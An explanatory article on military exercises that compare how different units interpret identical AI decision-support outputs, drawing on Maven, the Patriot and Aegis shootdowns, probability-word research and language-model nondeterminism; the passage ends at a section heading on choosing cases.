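# Military exercises that compare how different units interpret the same AI outputs

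## What these exercises are and what they compare

A same-input exercise is a military exercise in which several units separately receive the same material, including the same output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the organisers compare what each unit does with it. The name is descriptive, not an official military term. A unit here means any group the organisers compare, such as a crew, a headquarters staff, a service or a national contingent.

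An air-defence program might mark a radar track "probably hostile, 72% confidence". One crew might engage the track, another might hold fire and ask for a look from a second sensor, and a third might ignore the label and work from the raw radar picture. Since all three crews had the same track and label, their responses differed because of their training, orders, past experience with the software, or chance.

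If the figure is accurate, about 72 of every 100 tracks with that label are hostile and 28 are not. Whether a crew can accept 28 mistaken shots depends on its situation, which the label doesn't describe. A ship under missile attack might accept them, but a battery beside a civil air route could not. Crews of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft that they took for threats, so the problem is older than today's AI, but more people now work from outputs of this kind.

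### Decision-support systems and the example of Maven

The program in the example is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), software that uses AI to analyse data and offer identifications, rankings or plans that a person may accept or reject. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It uses intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the civilian harm a strike would cause for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the system offers a weapon that is closer but has a larger blast. The officers must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

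AI can support logistics and planning as well as targeting. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has published case studies on ammunition resupply and on the 72-hour cycle for scheduling air sorties. Two staffs could interpret the same proposed resupply plan as differently as two crews interpret the same radar label.

The best-known AI-DSS is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Image-recognition models scan satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. A user who selects a target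 then gets a ranked set of aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. People interpret the system's output at two points in this sequence, when they judge whether a box is right and when they decide whether to take the top-ranked option.

Analysts disagree about how well people interpret these outputs. CSIS holds that the software speeds up targeting without reducing rigour or the quality of judgment, but the evidence it cites measures productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that users under time pressure can hardly verify the software's recommendations, and that it has framed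 the decision before any human is involved. Staffing figures cannot settle this disagreement, but an organiser could partly test it by inserting a wrong label into the outputs and counting the units that notice.

All US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run American operations, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September. In October the US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). NATO's version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO has cleared it for its classified network (NATO, 2026).

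Officers don't always use the systems they have access to. Colonel Arnel David, who is in charge of the NATO rollout, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that many middle-ranking officers would rather stick with PowerPoint. That is one man's impression, but it suggests that two NATO staffs with the same system may already treat it quite differently.

The 2026 war with Iran was Maven's largest test in combat. According to CSIS, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's figure for the first 38 days is 13,000. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that classified use of the system had risen 89 percent from one month to the next, but the department declined to give specific examples of what it produced. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was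 betrayed by AI*, that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If so, the people need testing at least as much as the software does, and wartime totals don't measure how well they performed. None of these accounts describes two headquarters handling the same recommendation.

### Which differences matter

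In military usage, a joint operation involves several services of one country, and a coalition operation involves forces of several countries. The likely sources of disagreement differ between the two.

Within one country, services may differ in training and doctrine (official guidance on how to fight and use systems). The US Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes an eight-hour hands-on course that the Army has been developing for its own Maven operators. Another service with the same software may teach different habits, so a soldier and a marine could look at the same yellow box with different ideas of how carefully to check it.

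Coalitions add differences that training would not remove. Each country issues its forces rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force, and many also set national caveats, which limit what their forces may do in a coalition. A contingent that declines to fire on a 72% label may therefore be obeying its government. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026) found staffs tracking these caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". It also lists partners' weak trust in each other and in the technology among the obstacles to shared use. NATO cannot impose a common interpretation. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out that members differ in their ethical and threat assessments and that the alliance has no means of enforcing AI standards.

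Some differences come from misplaced trust, and researchers distinguish two forms. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, for example by following wrong advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it particularly where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the pace is fast. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment when the output should have been followed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes one way distrust starts. A force fields a model before anyone has identified how it fails, and operators learn not to trust it and bypass it.

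Both definitions depend on how much trust the output deserved, which an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone. The crew that ignored the radar label shows algorithm aversion if such labels are usually right and the crew had no better information. If the labels are right only half the time, ignoring them was sensible and the crew that fired relied on the label too much. The organisers therefore need to know the ground truth, the correct answer to each case, which the participants do not know.

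### The three conditions

A comparison between units supports conclusions about the units only if three things hold:

1. Every unit receives identical inputs: the same sensor data, intelligence, maps and background, in the same order and with the same time to respond.
2. Several units take part, and each works independently, without seeing or hearing what the others decide.
3. Every unit sees the same AI output, down to the wording, the confidence figure and the moment it appears.

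Training, doctrine, caveats, habits and command style stay free to vary, since these are what the organisers want to compare.

If the crew that fired also had a radio intercept that the others lacked, its decision may have reflected better evidence, and the organisers would learn little from the comparison about how it read the label. If the crews could talk to each other, two might have followed one confident officer, and the organisers would record agreement among three crews when they had only one judgment.

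Keeping the AI output constant is difficult because units with the same software can still get different outputs. Colonel David told Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* that the US combatant commands and NATO's military headquarters now have "the exact same software". Yet NATO says its version can run any AI model, and names models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. When CSIS described the US version, its language features ran on Claude, from the American company Anthropic. The data differ too. Poland signed a contract for its own Maven on 27 November 2026, and its defence minister promised that the keys, servers and information would belong to the Polish military alone, as Adamowski reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). A Polish staff and an American one could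 type the same question into the same product and get different answers. For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to capture one output and show it to everyone.

In a same-input exercise, units receive the same AI output and may disagree about what it means. NATO officials already worry about the opposite case, in which one person must choose between conflicting AI outputs. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, who directs the alliance's intelligence policy, describes a NATO commander who receives two contradictory reports because two members trained their own models on their own images. Lynch also asks which confidence thresholds are usable in which context, a question that applies to both situations. Even if allies agreed on how to train and document their models, one headquarters could act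 at 60% confidence and another only at 90%.

### How it differs from other tests

Armed forces already test AI-DSS in several ways, and it is easy to assume that one of them covers this ground.

An accuracy test runs the software on cases with known answers and counts its errors, without needing a crew. It shows whether outputs marked "72%" are correct about 72% of the time, which evaluators need to know before judging the crews, but not what a crew will do with the number. A 2025 CSET report therefore treats the human and the machine as a single system with its own strengths and limits. Units can also agree with one another and all be wrong. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school in the town of Minab, according to Breaking Defense. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence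 record that no one had adequately updated after the site changed. Ten staffs with that record might all have approved the target, and a comparison without ground truth would have scored them as highly consistent without detecting the error.

An interoperability test checks whether one country's systems can exchange data with another's. NATO regularly holds one called the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise. Officials told Janes that Maven would appear there in 2025 as a demonstration, outside the formal testing. A pass means that the label arrives intact on the allied screen. All three crews in the radar example received their labels, so an interoperability test would not have detected any differences in how they interpreted them.

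War games come closer, because they involve real staffs making decisions under pressure. But players' choices change what happens next, so once one team has fired and another has waited, nobody can compare their later decisions case by case. Many games that include AI also have a different aim. In the US "Mindgame" tournament, service members play against an AI-controlled enemy (Harper, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, 2026). In a NATO experiment at Oxford Brookes University, an AI agent recommended where to station a radar aircraft in a fictional clash with Russia. The benefit participants described to Forces News was speed, with one officer getting a six-page warning order in 45 seconds. The account mentions no second staff that received the same recommendation and used it differently.

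Red teaming is more similar to a same-input exercise. In a red-team exercise, people play an adversary and attack a plan, an organisation or a piece of software to find its weak points before a real enemy does. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, propose using AI-generated adversaries for this purpose in officer training. A same-input exercise also looks for failure on purpose. Units will rarely differ on routine cases, where the label is obviously right, so useful cases are deliberately hard, such as a confident label that is wrong, a correct label that looks absurd, or a recommendation based on an outdated record.

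A red team, however, tries to make the AI model fail, whereas a same-input exercise tests how people respond to the model's output, which the organisers may already know is wrong. A good red team also adapts to its opponent and exploits any weakness it finds, while the organisers of a same-input exercise must keep each case unchanged so that every crew sees the same one. Finally, a red team can succeed by breaking through once, but organisers can learn little about how units differ from one crew's mistake until they know what the other crews did with the same material.

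### What exists in public

No published exercise appears to have had exactly this declared purpose and met all three conditions. An armed force may have run one without sharing the results. Findings are poorly shared even within the US military. CSIS cites a 2025 report by congressional auditors that found the services had limited awareness of lessons from experiments with networked command systems.

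The same-input exercise is therefore an idea that combines elements that so far exist separately. Controlled experiments can give many people the same cases and the same machine advice, but participants often answer alone rather than as a crew with a commander and standing orders. Military trials, such as the US Air Force's DASH series, put working operators together with AI tools, usually to find out whether the tools help. Audits of professional judgment give the same files to several experts and measure how much their conclusions differ, often with no AI involved. Each provides evidence about part of the problem, but applying it to, say, a Polish and an American headquarters that receive the same Maven recommendation requires a further inference, which nobody appears to have tested in public.

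## Why units read the same output differently

The best-documented contrast between two services with similar machines comes from American air defence. The US Army operates Patriot, a land-based missile system, and the US Navy operates Aegis, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Both systems follow programmed rules and are older than today's AI, but both label radar tracks, and their crews decide how far to trust the labels.

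### Two services and their habits

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find that the two systems have closely matched settings. On either, operators can identify each track by hand from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They can also let the software identify tracks, or let it pick out the most threatening ones while a person gives the order to fire. In the fully automatic setting, the software fires unless a person stops it.

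Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to use the fully automatic setting by default, and noted that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics later faulted the training for stressing "rote drills" over judgment. The Navy relied more on human judgment than the Army did. Several qualified sailors identified each track in an engagement, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised sending aircraft to look at any contact that failed to reply. If time was short, though, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy, and the Navy did not tell its crews to hold fire when in doubt.

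*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to favour automatic fire. Hawley was involved with Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time as an Army psychologist. When the system entered service in 1984, the Army officially told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and it worked poorly in the crowded, ambiguous airspace where Patriot operates. The Army came to depend on the automatic mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Upgrades account for part of the change, since the original Patriot was not built to stop ballistic missiles. Hawley attributes much of the rest to self-congratulation after the war.

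### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a British Tornado jet began descending towards a nearby base. The crew's radar screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

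The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew that shot down the jet had obeyed its rules of engagement. It listed the crew's training as one of the contributing factors, because it taught operators to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet changed course. The inquiry also found a fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

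*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and said the crew had followed procedures. British and American investigators had shared information openly, and their findings are compatible, but the British inquiry named Patriot's software, doctrine and training as contributing factors, while the American announcement focused on the aircraft. Allies can evidently weigh the same evidence differently even with months to study it.

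After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put their launchers on standby, which let the software stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, where a launcher returning to ready would fire at once. One launcher fired, and its missile, with no ballistic missile to hit, homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

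Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

Despite these failures, Patriot had a good record against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The panel judged that a largely automatic protocol and operators trained to trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack but poorly suited a sky full of friendly aircraft. Whether a crew trusts a system too much therefore depends partly on what is flying.

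### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, even though the ship's sensor data were accurate. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's own recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route.

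Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and that people had to make that judgment. The system supplied altitude, speed, course and IFF replies for the crew to interpret.

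The ship briefly picked up a military IFF code, probably from a plane on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, and an operator attached it to the airliner. From then on, most of the air-defence team believed the contact was an F-14. A sailor responsible for tracking aircraft repeatedly announced that it was losing altitude. Three others supported this, though the investigators could not establish that they had reached the conclusion independently. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was busy with a gun battle against Iranian small boats and relied on that officer. A single misreading could therefore spread through the whole crew without each person checking the screen.

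*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, offers an explanation for at least one report that the airliner was descending. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, to match the one used by another American ship, and reassigned the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he received correctly described the jet, not the airliner.

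The display design may have made such errors more likely. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, reports that in the 1970s an engineer at the company that built Aegis pushed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. The article also argues that the system should have alerted operators when it reassigned a track number.

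If Cox's account is right, part of the error came from accepting the system's answer at face value. That complicates the usual reading of the case, which Kahn and colleagues share, as an instance of harmful bias against automation, in contrast to the Patriot crews' excessive trust. Even senior officers who reviewed the same record disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of it might have been pivotal, whereas Crowe doubted it would have settled the decision either way.

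Another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, tracked the same airliner and had also received word that it was an F-14, but reached the opposite conclusion. Its commander, David Carlson, ordered radio warnings and then had the ship's missile radar illuminate the aircraft, a step that would probably have made a fighter pilot react. The aircraft did not react, emitted none of the signals typical of an F-14 and kept climbing, so Carlson judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

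This is the closest that either story comes to a same-input comparison. The two crews had the same label and tracked the same flight. Both belonged to the US Navy, so a difference between services cannot explain why they disagreed. But the Sides had its own radar data and was not fighting small boats at the time, and two crews are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

### Why the contrast is not an experiment

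The Army and Navy record makes it plausible that training and doctrine shape how people use similar machines, but it cannot show how large the effect is because the incidents also differed in other ways. Patriot crews in 2003 were there to stop ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was defending itself at close quarters near a joint civilian and military airfield, and the incidents were fifteen years apart. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it cannot show what that crew had learned.

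The choice of cases is also a problem because shootdowns get investigated, whereas a crew that correctly ignores a false label may leave no public record. Two or three disasters cannot show how often Army crews accept wrong labels or how often Navy crews reject correct ones.

*Machine Failing* also proposes a rival cause, the "waterfall" process that contractors used for both systems. In this process, developers finalize the requirements early and operators test the product near the end, when changes are expensive. According to the article, confusing displays and brittle software put the crews at a disadvantage before training or doctrine had any effect. If so, soldiers at an Aegis console might have made the same mistakes as the sailors.

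### Further sources of difference in a coalition

When several countries work together, their responses can diverge even if their crews have had identical training.

Rules of engagement can change what a crew does without changing what it believes. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers gave specific approval. A crew that saw the missile symbol could fire before that order but had to wait for approval after it, however it interpreted the symbol. National caveats restrict only some of a coalition's units in this way, so an observer who records only the shots will mistake a difference in permission for a difference in interpretation.

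Legal tests leave room for judgment too. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most NATO members have ratified and the United States has not, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States accepts a similar rule, but neither version gives a number for "excessive", so two legal advisers can accept the same AI estimate of civilian casualties and still disagree about whether a strike is lawful. Self-defence rules also require judgment. After an Iraqi attack on the USS Stark in 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received rules making clear that they could respond to "hostile intent" before anyone shot at them. The crew of the Vincennes treated two boats turning towards the ship as showing such intent, but another country's lawyers might have wanted more evidence.

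Restrictions on releasing intelligence can leave allies with the same label but different reasons to believe it. American documents marked NOFORN may not go to foreign nationals, and the US Department of Defense investigation drew on sources classified above SECRET/NOFORN. If an AI system labels a building a command post partly because of such a source, the American staff may be able to see the source while an allied staff sees only the label, so the allied staff has good reason to be more doubtful. Units can also lack information for ordinary reasons. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no codes loaded for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

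Language is an obvious hazard, although these incidents do not isolate its effect. The order that led to the F-18 shootdown passed between Americans in plain English, and it still had a consequence the speaker did not intend. Many members of a multinational staff have to handle such orders in a language they learned as adults. If a system's output is translated, "probable" may have several equivalents that suggest different degrees of doubt.

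Units that use the same product can have different software settings and so see different outputs, which from outside may look like a difference in interpretation. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and the Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. With narrower settings, the Tornado might never have appeared as a missile. Aegis can remove tracks from the display if they meet set criteria for being false, such as clutter caused by weather, so two ships with different criteria could receive the same radar returns and show their crews different pictures. An AI-DSS that hides detections below a chosen confidence level creates the same problem. A headquarters with a 70% cut-off would not see a possible launcher detected at 65%, while one with a lower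 cut-off could.

Finally, some official terms have no shared definition. American policy has long required "positive human control" over automated air defences, but Hawley notes that nobody has clearly defined it and that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. One ally might accept a single click of approval, while another might expect the operator to check the evidence first. Labels can also be unclear. Before the Vincennes crew called the airliner an F-14, its designation was "unidentified assumed hostile". "Unidentified" meant that the crew did not know what the aircraft was, but Crowe wrote that as long as it might be hostile, the captain had to treat it as he would an F-14.

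### What "likely" means to different readers

Words for probability are the best-studied example of terms that people believe they all understand the same way. Staff officers use them constantly in reports and briefings, and an AI system that writes summaries will use them too.

*Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977) describes an experiment by NATO intelligence analysts who were worried that readers would interpret the same words differently. Twenty-three officers, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general, read sentences about the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia. The sentences were identical except for the expression of probability, such as "highly likely" or "almost certain". For each sentence, the officers gave the percentage they would assign if they read it in an intelligence article.

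The officers largely agreed about "better than even", but their answers for most other expressions varied widely, though all of them were used to reading intelligence reports. To reduce such disagreement, Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, had proposed a range of percentages for each common expression in 1964. The officers knew Kent's scale, but their answers did not follow it. Publishing a standard, or even teaching it, does not ensure that people will apply it.

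Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, reproduced the results in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* and suggested that readers differ so much because words like "likely" have little fixed meaning, so readers interpret them using the context and what they already believe. In the NATO experiment, an officer who thought an invasion improbable might have given "likely" a lower number than a colleague who was expecting one. The answers may therefore reflect both how officers understood the word and how they viewed the Soviet Union.

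The problem also affects people who work closely together. Barclay and colleagues describe an analyst who wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and, when asked, said this meant a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped prepare the statement put it at 80%, though both had thought they agreed. People can also disagree less than they think. Heuer argued for months with a colleague over whether a source was genuine, each saying his own view was "probably" right. When they gave numbers, each claimed at least 51%, and the argument ended because both saw how uncertain they were.

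The NATO experiment gave many military readers identical material, as a same-input exercise would. But it compared individuals rather than crews or staffs, and the sentences were not machine-generated. The handbook does not break the answers down by nationality, so we cannot tell whether officers from one country agreed more closely with each other than with their allies. The readers also did not have to act on the sentences, and an officer who reads "likely" as 60% might still give the same order as one who reads it as 85%.

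### Official scales and their limits

NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine defines "likely" as 60 to 90% and "highly likely" as anything above 90%. A table in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares this scale with those of the European Food Safety Authority, where "likely" means 66 to 90%, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it means 66 to 100%. An event with a 95% chance is therefore "highly likely" in NATO's terms, but the climate panel could correctly call it "likely". The US intelligence community and Britain's Defence Intelligence have their own scales, so an officer who moves between a national headquarters and a NATO one may have to learn a new meaning for a familiar word.

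Readers who follow the same scale exactly can still interpret a term very differently. NATO's range for "likely" runs from 60% to 90%. If a vehicle is reported as "likely" hostile, one reader can correctly take that to mean a 40% chance that it is not hostile, and another a 10% chance, so the first would see four times the risk of striking the wrong vehicle.

One proposed improvement is to base the scale on what people already take the words to mean. *Verbal probabilities* describes doing this with a membership function, which gives every percentage a value from 0 (does not fit the phrase at all) to 1 (fits it completely). Researchers can then place the boundaries where most readers would put them. For example, the article gives 83% as the average intelligence analyst's understanding of "very likely", but 83% is only "likely" on NATO's scale.

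A simpler remedy is to print the numerical range that each probability word stands for. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, by David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, discusses an experiment that tested this with NATO's scale on 1,202 people recruited online. Each person read a fictional intelligence assessment that gave probabilities as words, as words with their numerical ranges, or as ranges alone. Readers' interpretations matched the official scale significantly better on several measures of agreement when they could see the ranges.

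The experiment is stronger evidence than the 1977 study because it compares remedies and has far more participants. But those participants were members of the public reading at their own computers. Trained headquarters staff might do better with words alone, or they might ignore a scale they knew, as the 23 officers did. The experiment also measured whether readers understood the probability as intended, but not whether they would make the same decision.

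### What a confidence score repairs

An AI-DSS that displays "72%" avoids the ambiguity of "likely", which one unit might read as 60% and another as 90%. If every unit in an exercise receives the same number and their responses still differ, the organisers can rule out different readings of a probability word as the cause. The units may still have understood the number differently.

A percentage may describe how often the software is right in general, or how likely it is to be right about a particular track. These can be very different, as Heuer showed with an example from the Vietnam War. A fighter fires on a pilot, who identifies it as Cambodian. In tests, the pilot identified 80% of aircraft correctly, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15% are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian fighters and mistake 17 of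 the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 reports of a Cambodian fighter would be right, so the chance that this fighter was Cambodian is 41%, even though the pilot is right 80% of the time.

The effect is much stronger when threats are rare. Suppose that a program classifies 99.9% of both hostile and friendly tracks correctly, and that there are 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, roughly the ratio of coalition sorties to Iraqi missiles in 2003. Among 4,001 tracks, it would almost certainly flag the hostile one and would also flag about four friendly ones, so a flagged track would have about a one in five chance of being hostile. A developer could truthfully display either 99.9%, the program's accuracy, or 20%, the chance that a flagged track is hostile. A crew that mistakes the first figure for the second will fire far too readily, while one that accounts for how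 much friendly traffic there is may seem needlessly suspicious even though its doubts are justified.

A score can also become inaccurate when the software is used in a different region. If the developers calculated the 72% score in a region where a third of tracks were hostile, it will be too high where almost none are. A local unit may know this and adjust for it, while a newly arrived ally may not.

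Units may also reach different conclusions when a recommendation depends on several conditions. A proposed strike may require that the software has identified the vehicle correctly, that the vehicle is still there and that the road is open. If each condition has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A fourth such condition would lower it to 24%. Heuer warned that people tend to average such figures, which would leave the answer at 70%. One staff might multiply the figures and reject the strike while another averages them and approves it, even though both read every number correctly.

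Even when a crew understands a probability perfectly, its decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Decision analysis, the subject of Barclay and colleagues' handbook, combines the probability of each outcome with its value. If *p* is the chance that a track is hostile, *W* the harm done by shooting down a harmless aircraft and *M* the harm done by letting an attacker through, firing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a missed attack would be nine times as bad as a mistaken shot, the crew should fire at anything above 10%. If the mistaken shot would be nine times as bad, it should wait for more than 90%. At 72%, firing makes sense only if a mistaken shot would be less than about 2.6 times as bad as a missed attack. By this rule, the ship under missile attack and the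 battery beside a civil air route can believe the same score and act in opposite ways.

In most headquarters, one person sees the score and another makes the decision. The captain of the Vincennes usually relied on what his officers told him instead of reading the detailed console data himself. If an operator sees 72% and tells the commander that the track is "probably hostile," the commander may take that to mean 60% or 90%.

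## Preparing identical inputs and a fair comparison

The organisers of a same-input exercise have to decide what every crew will see before the first crew starts. Many AI systems now use a language model to write their output, and the model can give different answers to the same question even when the software, data and settings are the same.

### Recording the AI output

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can turn off the random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

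Even then the answers can differ, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, so a crew's answer can depend on how many other people are using the same server.

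The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and all the later text builds on that choice. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

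That difference would not lead anyone to fire a missile, but a model's verdict can also change when the same request is repeated. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent the same 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular company's service. Every request asked whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a requirement, and each deployment received it five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request. On one request, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times in a single day. If three crews each put that request to a live system, they could receive three different answers, and organisers could mistake the effect of those answers for a difference in how the crews interpret them.

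Turning off the randomness was mostly impossible. Eight of the deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. The cited evidence was also less stable than the verdicts. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests but cited different passages on 23, so two crews could receive the same verdict and check it against different passages.

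Longer outputs vary more. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked models to pick out the main themes in customer comments. They scored the change between two lists from 0 for a complete match to 1 for nothing in common, so two lists of five themes that share one score 0.8. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.765 when given the same 1,000 comments each time, and 0.104 when it worked from a stored set of categories. An AI summary of 1,000 patrol reports could easily vary in the same way.

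Military advice has also varied in this way, at least from older models. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models advise an American president in a fictional crisis over Taiwan. Repeated runs of the same model produced recommendations with little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the random choice of tokens did. Letting each staff type its own question therefore adds another source of difference to an exercise.

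Showing every crew a saved copy of one output avoids these problems. The copy has to include the label, the confidence figure, the explanation, the sources a user can open and the delay before each item appears. Organisers should also record the exact software version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers can replace a model without changing its name. The output can also depend on which service is used to reach the model. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its text on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service but on only two through Amazon's. A rehearsal the day before does not guarantee the same output in the exercise, since Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout each day but changed one or two of them overnight.

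Engineers can make a live model repeatable if they control the server. Suzuki got 700 identical outputs from an open model over two days by using software that keeps the order of additions fixed. In a test with eight simultaneous senders, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests when this setting was off. The run took 18% longer with it on. Output still changed with the type of graphics processor, so two allies with different hardware could get different answers. A repeatable system is most useful while organisers are preparing cases. If they remove one radio intercept and run the system again, they know that any change in the label came from removing it.

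Every crew also needs the same screen, because a yellow box on a wall display may not be the same input as that box on a tablet. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on how to test, with doctors, software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans. It lists the marks' size, shape, number and timing among the things that can affect how well a doctor performs.

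A drawback of recorded outputs is that officers cannot ask follow-up questions, which those who use Maven expect to do. Organisers can prepare and save answers to the most likely questions, and keep a list of those they failed to foresee. It is also a finding if one service asks far more unforeseen questions than another.

### Choosing the cases

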